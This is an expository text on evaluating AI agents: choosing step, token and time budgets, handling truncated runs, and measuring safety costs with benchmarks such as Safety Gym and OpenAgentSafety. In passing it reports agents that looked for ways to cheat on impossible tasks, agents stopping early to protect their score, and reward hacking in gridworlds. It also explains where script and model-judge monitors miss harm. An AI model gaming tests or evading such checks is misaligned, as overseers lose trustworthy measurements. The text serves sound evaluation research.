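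## How many steps should an agent be allowed?

A clean record over 300 runs means little if each run lasted only ten commands, because the agent had hardly any time to finish a hard job or do any damage. Before choosing a step limit, an evaluator has to decide whether the limit is part of the task itself or exists only for the test.

### Deadlines and interruptions

A step limit can be part of the task or just a way for the evaluator to save money. If the task is to free 20 GB within 30 commands, an agent that needs 31 has failed. If the owner just wants the space and the evaluator stops the agent after 30 commands, the run is unfinished, and we don't know whether the agent would have succeeded.

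Reinforcement-learning researchers distinguish termination from truncation. A run terminates when something in the task ends it, such as success, a crash, an expired deadline or the agent declaring that it is done. An evaluator truncates a run by stopping it when it could have continued.

Pardo and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explained why the distinction matters in training. If the task has a deadline, the agent needs to observe how much time is left, because the best action depends on it. With two commands left, the laptop agent should clear the cache at once, but with thirty left it can first check what each folder contains. If the limit is only there for convenience, the learning algorithm should not treat the last moment it observed as the end. Many algorithms keep an estimate $V$ of the return still to come. After a final reward $r$, the value they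 should learn from is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the run terminated} \\ r + \gamma V(h') & \text{if the evaluator truncated it,} \end{cases}$$

where $h'$ is the history up to the last observation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose a simulated car earns one point per second. One run ends in a crash after 60 seconds, and another reaches a 60-second time limit. Both have a return of 60, but only the second car could have gone on earning. An algorithm that assigns no future value in either case learns that driving safely in the last second is as bad as being about to crash. For the same reason, an average return of 60 describes the first minute and can't tell an evaluator how long the car drives safely.

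Some limits are less obvious than a step count. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks in seven languages, ends a run when the agent declares that it has finished, reaches 30 steps, or repeats the same action five times in a row. The repetition rule saves money, but it also cuts off agents that might have tried something else on the sixth attempt.

### Steps, tokens, time or money

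The unit of the budget also affects which agent looks better:

| Unit | Agents it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Those that do a lot in each step, for example by writing long scripts | Harnesses define a step differently |
| Tokens | Those that write little and keep their history short | Evaluators count tokens differently |
| Wall-clock time | Fast models on fast servers | Results change with hardware and server load |
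| Money | Cheap models | Prices change |

The same step limit can allow different numbers of actions in different harnesses. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on arranging and animating objects in the 3D program Blender to match images. With the same step limits, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5 out of 100 in one harness and 34.6 in another. The harnesses divide image reading, editing and rendering into steps differently. They also differ in their prompts and in how they manage the model's history, so how they count steps may explain only part of the gap.

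Whether the limit is on time or tokens can also change which agents do better. In *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs that solve large optimization problems by splitting them into parts. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Luna finished faster than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol but used 2.2 to 3.2 times as many tokens. A tight time limit would therefore favour the two Luna models, while a tight token limit would favour the other two.

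Token counts need particular care because a language model usually reads its whole history again at every step. If each step adds $c$ tokens to the history, a run of $n$ steps processes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} ct = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 1,000 new tokens per step, 100 steps come to 5.05 million tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. Doubling a token limit therefore allows only about 1.4 times as many steps. Companies that serve models can store the part of the history that hasn't changed and charge less for it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each run 5 million tokens but counts stored input at a tenth of the weight of new input, and output at twice the weight. With the discount for stored input alone, the 100-step run would count as about 0.6 million tokens. A published limit of 5 million tokens is therefore hard to interpret without the counting rule.

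An evaluator can compare limits in different units by converting them using real runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), did this for two programming benchmarks that normally limit time or turns. The researchers measured how many tokens their own agents had used by the time the usual limit would have applied.

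### Success as a function of the budget

Let $T$ be the amount of budget a run has used when it first succeeds, with $T = \infty$ if it never would. The success-by-budget curve is

$$F(b) = P(T \le b), \qquad \hat F(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[T_i \le b],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that an evaluator carries out ten runs of up to 100 steps, and that six of them succeed, at steps 6, 9, 14, 22, 40 and 85. The estimated success rate is then 20% for a limit of 10 steps, 40% for 25, 50% for 50 and 60% for 100. One set of long runs gives the score for every smaller limit at no extra cost.

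This shortcut works only if the agent would have taken the same first $b$ steps under the smaller limit. An agent that knows the limit may plan around it. If the laptop agent is told it has 100 commands, it might use the first 20 to survey the disk. If the evaluator cuts that run off at command 10, the run will look like a failure, but the agent might have succeeded if it had known from the start that it had only ten. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* can check their remaining time and tokens whenever they like, so the first hour of their ten-hour runs doesn't show what they would do if they had only one hour. For such agents, the evaluator needs separate runs at each limit.

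Success also has to last, or the run has to end when it occurs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) started agents afresh at each budget and made them keep working until it ran out. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, partly because agents with larger budgets abandoned correct answers they had reached with smaller ones. The share of runs that are correct when the budget runs out can fall as the budget grows, even though $F$ can't, because $F$ counts the first success. That share is more relevant than $F$ if nobody is there to stop the agent once it gets the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues tested both situations. Some agents learned after each submission whether it was right, and their runs ended at the first correct one. Others learned only that the system had saved their answer.

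### Runs that reach the limit

Statisticians call an observation censored if it stopped before the outcome was known. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave models school arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong result. One model, nemotron-3-ultra, made 1,000 runs with a limit of 50 steps. It answered correctly in 831 and wrongly in 41, stopped without an answer in 49, and reached the limit in 79. Its score depends on what the evaluator does with the unfinished runs:

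| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 79 as failures | 831 / 1,000 | 83.1% |
| Leave out the 79 | 831 / 921 | 90.2% |
| Leave out every run without an answer | 831 / 872 | 95.3% |
| Assume all 79 would have succeeded | 910 / 1,000 | 91.0% |

The 83.1% is the right figure for how often the model succeeds within 50 steps. With unlimited steps, the same runs would have succeeded between 83.1% and 91.0% of the time. Leaving out the 79 runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which is doubtful because an agent that has reached step 50 on a school arithmetic problem is usually struggling. The 95.3% is also useful because it measures how far a user can trust an answer the model gives.

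Reporting runs that exceed the step limit separately from wrong answers can reveal differences that a single score hides. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search a memory of past conversations to answer questions. They let every run finish, then counted it as a success only if the answer was right and the agent had stayed within a budget of two searches. With the memory system Mem0 at its largest size, the small model Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer within the budget in 85.6% of runs, while the larger Qwen3-32B exceeded the budget in 83.6%. Both scored very low, but Qwen3-8B needs better answers, while Qwen3-32B needs fewer searches or a larger budget.

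Combining runs that had different limits is a common source of error. AI safety institutes and other government bodies ran two unnamed open-source models on hacking tasks with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens (*International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026). To estimate the success rate at other limits, they pooled the runs and counted each as a success at a given limit if it had succeeded within that many tokens. Above 2.5 million tokens, this method counts runs that stopped at the lower limit as failures, although some might have succeeded with more tokens.

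Suppose that 50 runs have the lower limit and 50 the higher one. In each group, five succeed within 2.5 million tokens, and in the second group nine of the remaining 45 succeed between 2.5 and 5 million. Pooling gives 19 successes in 100 runs, or 19% at 5 million tokens, although the runs that actually had 5 million tokens succeeded 28% of the time. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, estimates the chance of success in each interval from only the runs that the evaluator observed there:

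$$\hat F(b) = 1 - \prod_{j}(1 - q_j).$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of those runs that succeeded in interval $j$, and the product covers the intervals up to $b$. In the example, $q_1 = 0.1$ and $q_2 = 9/45 = 0.2$, so the estimate is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 28\%$. Runs in which the agent gave up should stay in the denominator, because their outcome is known and a larger budget would not have changed it.

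### How much do larger budgets help?

Published results on larger budgets range from large gains to none. The largest budgets are in AISI's cybersecurity work, including *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026).

| Source | Tasks | Change in limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 3D scenes | 10 to 150 steps | Scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points |
| Ranaldi and colleagues | Office work | 10 to 30 steps | Scores rose by 5.6 to 13.0 points |
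| Ranaldi and colleagues | Office work | 30 to 50 steps | Scores rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points |
| Seah and colleagues | Hacking (Model E) | 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost no gain |
| Adeniji and colleagues | Arithmetic (nemotron-3-ultra) | 50 to 150 steps | No clear gain |
| AISI | Hacking | 10 to 50 million tokens | About 8% of tasks solved only in this range |

On SceneActBench, the gain from extra steps depended heavily on the task. They raised scores by an average of 51.3 points when agents had to work out where a picture had been taken from. For reproducing the movement of doors and drawers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 6.1. The ranking of the eleven agents also changed as the limit grew, so which agent came out ahead depended partly on the limit. But Zhao and colleagues ran each agent only once per case, so chance may explain some of the reordering.

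WorldBench's tasks are much shorter, with reference solutions of two to five actions. EuroLLM-9B still reached a 30-step limit in 58% of its runs, but allowing 20 more steps raised its success rate by only 1.1 points. Ranaldi and colleagues found that agents used the extra steps to inspect the same files again and make unproductive edits. The six models they tested ranked in the same order at every limit.

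The joint government exercise found the same pattern on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. Doubling the token limit barely changed Model E's success rate, even though the model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed runs. This result compares the two limits directly, so the pooled curve's bias can't explain it. In 55% of its runs on the exercise's hacking tasks, Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs because it usually gave up much earlier.

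Adeniji and colleagues tried three step limits (25, 50 and 150) and two limits on the tokens per turn, with three random seeds and 30 problems each time. They attribute 59 of nemotron-3-ultra's 71 misses to runs that a limit cut off. Averaged over the three seeds, the model solved 25.0 problems at the usual settings, 26.3 with 150 steps and 26.0 with more tokens per turn, and the differences could easily be chance. With the first seed alone, the budget appeared to have a clear effect (21, 24 and 27 problems), but the model solved 27 at the usual settings with each of the other two seeds. Raising the step limit from 25 to 150 reduced unfinished runs only from 19 to 17 out of 180, so a model that hasn't solved a school arithmetic problem in 25 steps will probably not solve it in 150.

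AISI's results for recent models are very different. In its March tests with the security company Irregular, models released since November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget, where the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper.

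AISI also has a plausible explanation for the differences between benchmarks. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. WorldBench's tasks are much shorter.

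Task length can't fully explain the gains from a larger budget, because Model E gained almost nothing on hard hacking tasks. The model also has to be able to use the extra budget. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise found that extra time helps only informed or capable agents. Feedback matters too. AISI's agents learned when they had solved a hacking task, which is realistic when the task is to find a secret code but not when it is to write a report. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

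### One long run or several restarts

An evaluator with a budget $B$ for one task can spend it on a single run or on $k$ fresh runs of $B/k$ each. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is pass@k for runs of that length,

$$1 - \bigl(1 - F(B/k)\bigr)^k,$$

which the evaluator compares with $F(B)$. Take a budget of 100 steps and four restarts of 25 steps:

| Task | $F(25)$ | One run of 100 steps | Four runs of 25 steps |
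|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds early or gets stuck | 40% | 50% | 87% |
| Agent needs long preparation | 5% | 60% | 19% |

In the first case, a run that hasn't succeeded by step 25 has probably gone wrong, so starting over is better than continuing for another 75 steps. In the second, each restart throws away work that the agent needs. If the chance of success were the same at every step, the two strategies would do equally well.

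As with pass@k in general, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each task separately. Using a benchmark's average success rate instead would overestimate the benefit of restarts, which don't help with tasks the agent can't solve.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same 15 hard programming tasks with different budgets and found that the better method depended on the budget. With 1,000 tokens in total, independent attempts solved 80.0% of the tasks and one continuous loop of testing and revising solved 57.8%. With 5,000, the loop solved 93.3% and independent attempts solved 77.8%. Fresh attempts apparently kept failing on the same few tasks, while the loop could learn from its errors. McFadyen and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. Splitting a budget among parallel attempts helped most on question-answering benchmarks and least where the agent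 works in a persistent environment.

A token budget favours restarts more than a step budget does when the model rereads its history at each step. A run with a quarter of the tokens then gets about half as many steps, so four of these shorter runs can take about twice as many steps in total as one long run. Agents can reduce this difference by replacing old parts of their history with a summary, as McFadyen and colleagues' agents did.

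An agent can also use what it learned from a failure when it retries. In DecompGym, 39% of retries succeeded when the model started afresh, compared with 66% when it first diagnosed the failed attempt and then used the diagnosis to revise the code. The difference came mainly from failures whose cause was given in the feedback. The two methods performed similarly when models had up to ten attempts, with nine of the twelve models solving every problem by starting afresh and ten by using the diagnosis.

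Restarts have the same drawback as pass@k when failed attempts do damage. If each run has a 2% chance of causing harm, four restarts have a 7.8% chance of causing it at least once.

### Comparing agents at the same budget

A developer who gives a new agent a larger budget than its rival may mistake the effect of the budget for a better design. *AgentXploit* (2026) presents a system that looks for security holes in AI agents and succeeds on 59.3% of its test cases. The coding agent Codex succeeded on 38.4% with its default limit, 20.9 points lower, and on 46.3% with the same token limit per task as AgentXploit. The larger budget therefore accounted for more than a third of the gap, though 13.0 points remained.

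A weaker agent sometimes uses more tokens than a stronger one. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.748 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.478 with 34.5 million, so extra tokens can't explain GPT-6 Astra's lead.

Agents given the same step limit can also use very different shares of it. On SceneActBench, Claude Opus 4.6 used 82.9% of its allowed steps and GPT 5.4 at medium effort used 32.8%, yet they scored 48.9 and 48.7. Someone choosing between them would probably prefer the one that needs fewer steps. If two agents' curves of score against budget cross, one agent is better at small budgets and the other at large ones, so comparing them at a single budget isn't enough. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing successive generations of models over a wide shared range of budgets.

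### Choosing and reporting a limit

If an agent's real users have a deadline or a spending limit, the evaluator should test the agent under that limit, and tell the agent about it if users would. Otherwise, the evaluator can run a sample of tasks with a generous budget and see where the success curve levels off. Many late successes suggest that the limit is too low. Many unfinished runs are weaker evidence of this, as Model E shows.

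Irregular proposed choosing the limit by cost per success, which is the average spending per run divided by the success rate. Take these invented results:

| Limit (tokens) | Success rate | Average tokens per run | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 50 million |
| 10 million | 30% | 8.5 million | 28 million |
| 50 million | 38% | 34 million | 90 million |

The cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, so a company buying routine work might sensibly stop there. But an evaluator testing whether a model can break into a network would miss a fifth of its successes with that limit, and an attacker may be willing to pay for those extra successes. In AISI's March tests, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Most of the expense came from repeating runs over many tasks.

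A low step limit can hide harm for the same reason that it hides ability. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a safety rule at each step, about 3% of its 30-step runs will contain a violation, compared with 26% of its 300-step runs. Likewise, 300 clean runs of 30 steps rule out a violation rate above about 1% for runs of that length, but the rate for 300-step runs could still be as high as 9.5%, even if the risk per step never changes. If the risk rises later in a run, the short runs give no upper bound for the long ones. This is a realistic worry because the agents that looked for ways to cheat before the Hugging Face attack were usually those whose tasks had turned out to be impossible, and an agent may discover that its task is impossible only after trying for a while.

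Stopping a run can also make an agent look more harmful than it is. If the laptop agent has moved the photos to the trash by command 30 and would restore them at command 31, stopping it after command 30 leaves them in the trash. An agent can also stop early to protect its score, so the evaluator needs to record who or what ended each run.

AISI calls for evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, but many still don't. Readers also need to know how the evaluator counted tokens, whether the agent was told its budget, and how many runs succeeded, produced a wrong result, ended when the agent gave up, or reached the limit. For each budget, the evaluator can plot the share of runs that have succeeded and the share that have had a violation. If either curve is still rising at the limit, its last value is only a lower bound on the share the agent would reach with a larger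 budget.

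## How are safety costs measured?

To plot violations against the budget, an evaluator has to record harm separately from success. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually do this with a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and each step yields a reward. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions. Each cost function assigns a number to every step for one kind of harm, and the total has a set limit.

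Let $c_{i,t}$ be the cost of kind $i$ at step $t$, and let $C_i(\tau) = \sum_t c_{i,t}$ be its total over a run. The best agent is the one with the highest expected return among those that stay within every limit $d_i$ on average:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C_i(\tau)] \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

In the earlier laptop example, one cost could increase by 1 for each personal file the agent destroys, with a limit of 0. Another could increase by 1 for each private document it opens unnecessarily, with a limit of 2. The evaluator estimates expected costs the same way as the expected return, by averaging over independent runs.

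### Why harm needs its own number

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip pays \$20 and a collision costs \$200. A careful car makes 20 trips a day without a collision and earns \$400. A reckless one makes 30 trips, has one collision and also earns \$400, so you can't tell from their earnings which car is dangerous. If the fare rises to \$50, the reckless car earns \$1,300 and the careful one \$1,000. A limit on collisions would rule out the reckless car whatever the fare.

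In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that a designer can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. They also expect a cost function for hitting people to transfer between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product.

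Critics object that someone still has to write the cost function, and may get it wrong. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can train cost functions on human judgements, just as they do with reward functions. The objection still matters for evaluation, because a cost of zero only means that the agent did nothing that the cost function penalises.

### From hidden scores to cost signals

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents small environments in which an agent moves from cell to cell on a board. Each environment has a reward that the agent observes and a performance score that it doesn't. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal. The reward is 50 points for reaching the goal, minus 1 for each step. The performance score also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall, or 10 if it ends up in a corner, because the agent can't then push it back to where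 it was.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this environment, reports that pushing the box straight into the corner earns 45 points of reward but a hidden score of 35, while a detour to push it sideways earns 43 on both. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on their environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score where it differed from the reward.

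Researchers now use the same environments for language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports reward and hidden performance separately. Its prompts describe the board and the available actions but omit the goal and the safety rule, so that a model can't behave safely just because it recognises the test.

The hidden score combines harm with speed. A careful agent that takes 15 steps to reach the goal scores 35, the same as the agent that traps the box. An agent that stands still for all 100 steps harms nothing and scores −100. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless, idle agent can score below a harmful, successful one.

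Safety Gym, the set of environments that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, records costs separately from reward. Simulated robots have to reach targets, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. At each step, the environment reports a reward, plus a cost for each kind of hazard, by default 1 for an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Some of the simpler environments contain a vase that the robot can hit without adding to the cost, so an agent with a total cost of 0 may still have hit it.

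Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) follow the same approach in *CRAX*, with a much faster simulator. They trained agents with eight methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, using ten random seeds, and evaluated each trained agent over 128 runs. They called an agent safe if its average total cost per run was below 25. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym, instead reports cost as a multiple of the limit, so any value above 1.00 exceeds the limit.

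In CRAX, P3O earned the highest reward among the safe agents in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but it exceeded the cost limit in 29% of the combinations. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty for costs during training, stayed within the limit in 96% of them but earned the highest reward among the safe agents in only two. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks a limit below every agent that keeps it, so by their rule P3O's high rewards in some combinations don't make up for exceeding the limit in others.

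A limit may also be too high to test anything. On two of the easiest tasks, even an agent trained to ignore costs stayed below the limit of 25. Running such an agent is a simple way to check whether a limit has any effect. The limit also affects reward. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 25 to 15, PPO-Lagrangian lost much more reward than it gained when they raised it to 35.

### Final states and trajectories

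The evaluator can look for harm in the final state of the environment or throughout the trajectory. If an agent makes a folder of private photos public, notices the mistake and makes it private again, the final state looks fine, but someone may have copied the photos while the folder was public. A final-state check also misses cases where the agent tries to delete the photos but fails because it lacks permission.

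*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes a similar case in customer service. A caller mentions a booking number, and the agent changes the booking without checking the caller's identity. The caller is the account holder, so the final state is correct, but someone who had guessed the number could have changed the booking in the same way.

Trajectory checks can exaggerate harm if they count every risky step. If the laptop agent moves the photos to the trash and restores them a moment later, the owner has lost nothing. Evaluators disagree about blocked attempts. Under the same study's rules for general-assistant tasks, the judge should not flag dangerous code that a sandbox stopped. OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office and programming tasks, labels an unsuccessful attempt at an unsafe action as unsafe. Recording completed, undone and blocked harm separately would let readers apply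 either rule.

### Rules and model judges

Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, used both kinds of check on 356 tasks. A script written for each task examined the final state for specific harm, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. A language model, GPT-4.1, read the trajectory and labelled it safe, unsafe and completed, unsafe but incomplete, or a failure that ended before the agent encountered the risk. The unsafe rates below leave out these failures:

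| Model | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to the scripts | Judged safe, but unsafe by script | Ended before the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 6.9% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 6.7% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 5.7% | 45.0% |
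| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 6.6% | 43.3% |

The scripts give o3-mini the lowest unsafe rate of any model, and the judge gives it the highest. The two rates differ by 40 percentage points, so in at least 40% of the runs that reached the risk, the judge reported unsafe behaviour that the scripts didn't detect. In some of these runs, the agent probably tried to do something unsafe and failed. Others may have involved harmful messages, which the scripts aren't designed to recognise.

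The judge and the scripts give Claude Sonnet 4 the same unsafe rate, 49%, but they don't flag all the same runs. In 15% of tasks, the judge labelled a run safe when the script found harm, which is the only kind of disagreement the study counts. Because the totals match, the judge must have flagged just as many runs that the scripts passed. Counting a run as unsafe if either method flags it would raise the model's rate to at least 64%. The judge often missed small but consequential actions in tasks involving credentials such as passwords.

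Vijayvargiya and colleagues also had two experts label a random sample of GPT-4o's runs. The experts labeled 72% of them unsafe, compared with 36% for the judge. Part of the difference arose because the judge classified more runs as ending before the agent reached the risk (42%, compared with 21% for the experts). The judge often mistook a tool error for the end of the attempt. The unsafe rates in the table are therefore probably too low, although the experts checked only one model.

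A script is more reliable than a judge for harm that the evaluator can specify in advance, but a judge is more useful when nobody anticipated the harm. Both may miss harm in the same run, so the evaluator should have people read a random sample of the runs that neither flagged, as well as the disputed ones.

### What counts as one violation?

Even when evaluators agree on what happened, they can count it in different ways. Suppose three agents each make 100 runs, and the evaluator gives a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a severe one a weight of 1:

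| Agent | Record | Violations | Runs with a violation | Average of the worst weight in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 minor violations, all in one run | 12 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| B | One minor violation in each of three runs | 3 | 3 | 0.0075 |
| C | One severe violation in each of two runs | 2 | 2 | 0.0200 |

Agent C has the fewest violations, but they are the most serious. Agent A has the most violations, but they occur in the fewest runs. The total number of violations matters if each one hurts a different person. The number of affected runs is more useful if the first violation ruins the job.

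In a simulator, the total also depends on how long each contact lasts. A robot that spends 50 steps in one of Safety Gym's dangerous areas incurs a cost of 50. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, a robot touching two hazards at once incurred a cost of only 1 for that step. CRAX uses graded costs for some tasks. When a walking robot steps on a forbidden patch, the cost grows with the square of how far its foot is inside, so a foot halfway to the centre incurs a quarter of the cost of one at the centre. A total of 25 can therefore reflect very different behaviour on different tasks.

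### A study that keeps safety separate

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, applies severity weights to language-model agents as part of a broader study of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The study has twelve metrics in four dimensions:

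| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions and resource use across repeated runs | Outcomes vary a lot; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Success before and after tool faults, format changes and rewording of the request | Most agents cope well with faults and new formats, but rewording still causes failures |
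| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Confidence matches average success better than before, but often doesn't reveal which tasks will fail |
| Safety | How often agents break rules and how severe the worst breach is | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common breach |

To test robustness, the researchers worded each request five ways and made tools fail 20% of the time. To test predictability, they asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

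Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

$$S = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

Here $P(\text{violation})$ is the share of tasks with at least one violation, and severity is the weight of the worst violation in a task: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.4, its score is 0.96.

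Rabanser and colleagues treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint and leave the safety score out of the overall average, because severe harm is rare and an average would hide it. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks and is otherwise safe has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were one of four equally weighted dimensions, the catastrophes would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a slight improvement in consistency would make up for them.

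Their safety score is also an average, so it has a weaker form of the same problem. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, because the chosen weights make four minor breaches count as much as one catastrophe. With weights of 0.01 and 1, the expected harm from the agent with catastrophic violations would be 25 times the other's. For τ-bench, the study also breaks violations down by severity, which separates minor violations from catastrophic ones in a way the single score doesn't.

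The severity labels in the judge's instructions differ from those used to calculate the safety score. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions call a score of 6 to 8 "high" and list exposure of personal data as an example. The safety score calculation, however, classes scores up to 8 as medium at most, so such an exposure would normally get a weight of 0.5.

The study acknowledges that using a language model as a judge has reliability problems. Faulty tasks also distort safety scores. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the study uses only the other 26. Almost every agent had better safety scores on these 26 than on all 50. With so few tasks, an agent could cause no severe harm in any of them and still cause it in about 11% of new tasks.

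### Violations per run, step, kilometre or completed task

Whatever the evaluator counts, the result also depends on what it is divided by. Suppose three delivery robots each attempt 100 deliveries, and one step lasts one second:

| | Gives up early | Slow, direct route | Fast, longer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed deliveries | 2 | 60 | 40 |
| Distance | 4 km | 60 km | 100 km |
| Steps | 2,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
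| Violations | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| **Violations per run** | **0.04** | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **Violations per 1,000 steps** | 2.0 | **0.3** | 1.0 |
| **Violations per kilometre** | 1.00 | 0.20 | **0.10** |
| **Violations per completed delivery** | 2.00 | **0.20** | 0.25 |

The robot that gives up early looks safest per run only because it does very little and so has few violations, and it looks worst by every other measure. The slow robot looks best per step, partly because it takes more steps per kilometre. The fast robot looks best per kilometre because its longer route adds distance without adding deliveries.

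Someone who needs parcels delivered should compare violations per completed delivery, since a robot that gives up leaves the work for someone else to do. A city deciding whether to allow the robots on its streets may care more about violations per kilometre or per hour, and about how far the robots would travel in total. For any of these rates, the evaluator should divide the total violations by the total distance, steps or deliveries. Averaging the rates of individual runs would give a 20-metre run as much weight as a two-kilometre run.

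The same problem can affect simulator benchmarks. In several CRAX tasks, a run ends when a walking robot falls over. An agent that falls immediately has little time to incur costs, so its total cost per run may look good. One of the tasks adds a cost for falling, which reduces this advantage.

In OpenAgentSafety, which of two models looks safer depends on whether the unsafe rate is calculated over all tasks or only over runs that reached the risk. Among runs that reached the risk, GPT-5 was unsafe in 52.6% and DeepSeek-R1 in 62.8%. But DeepSeek-R1 failed before that point more often, so its unsafe rate over all tasks was about 32%, compared with 34% for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was slightly lower because it was less capable, and an improved version that got further could be unsafe more often. Excluding early failures is better for comparing how models respond to a risk, but each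 model's rate then comes from a different set of tasks.

A model's overall rate of unsafe behavior also depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user and in 86% of tasks where the user meant no harm but there was an easy, unsafe solution.

### Harm while the agent is learning

An agent that ends up safe may have caused a lot of damage while learning. This doesn't matter if all training happens in a simulator, but it does for a robot that learns in a factory. Leike and colleagues built an environment to test this, in which a robot crosses an island and breaks if it enters the water. The agent receives its distance from the water at every step and is supposed to stay out of the water throughout training.

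Ray and colleagues measure harm during learning with the cost rate, the total cost over the whole of training divided by the total number of steps. It allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths, although a long run can average away damage done early on. CRAX instead has a measure of cumulative violation,

$$V = \frac{1}{d}\times\text{average over training of } \max(C(t) - d,\, 0),$$

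where $C(t)$ is the average total cost per run after $t$ steps of training. It counts only the cost above the limit, while Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs, because they usually reflect real risk even below the limit.

Cost rate and cumulative violation can give different results. Suppose the limit is 25 and every run has the same length. One agent has a cost of 25 per run throughout training. Another has a cost of 50 per run during the first half of training and 0 during the second half. Their cost rates are the same, but cumulative violation is 0 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. Yet the second agent is safer once training is over.

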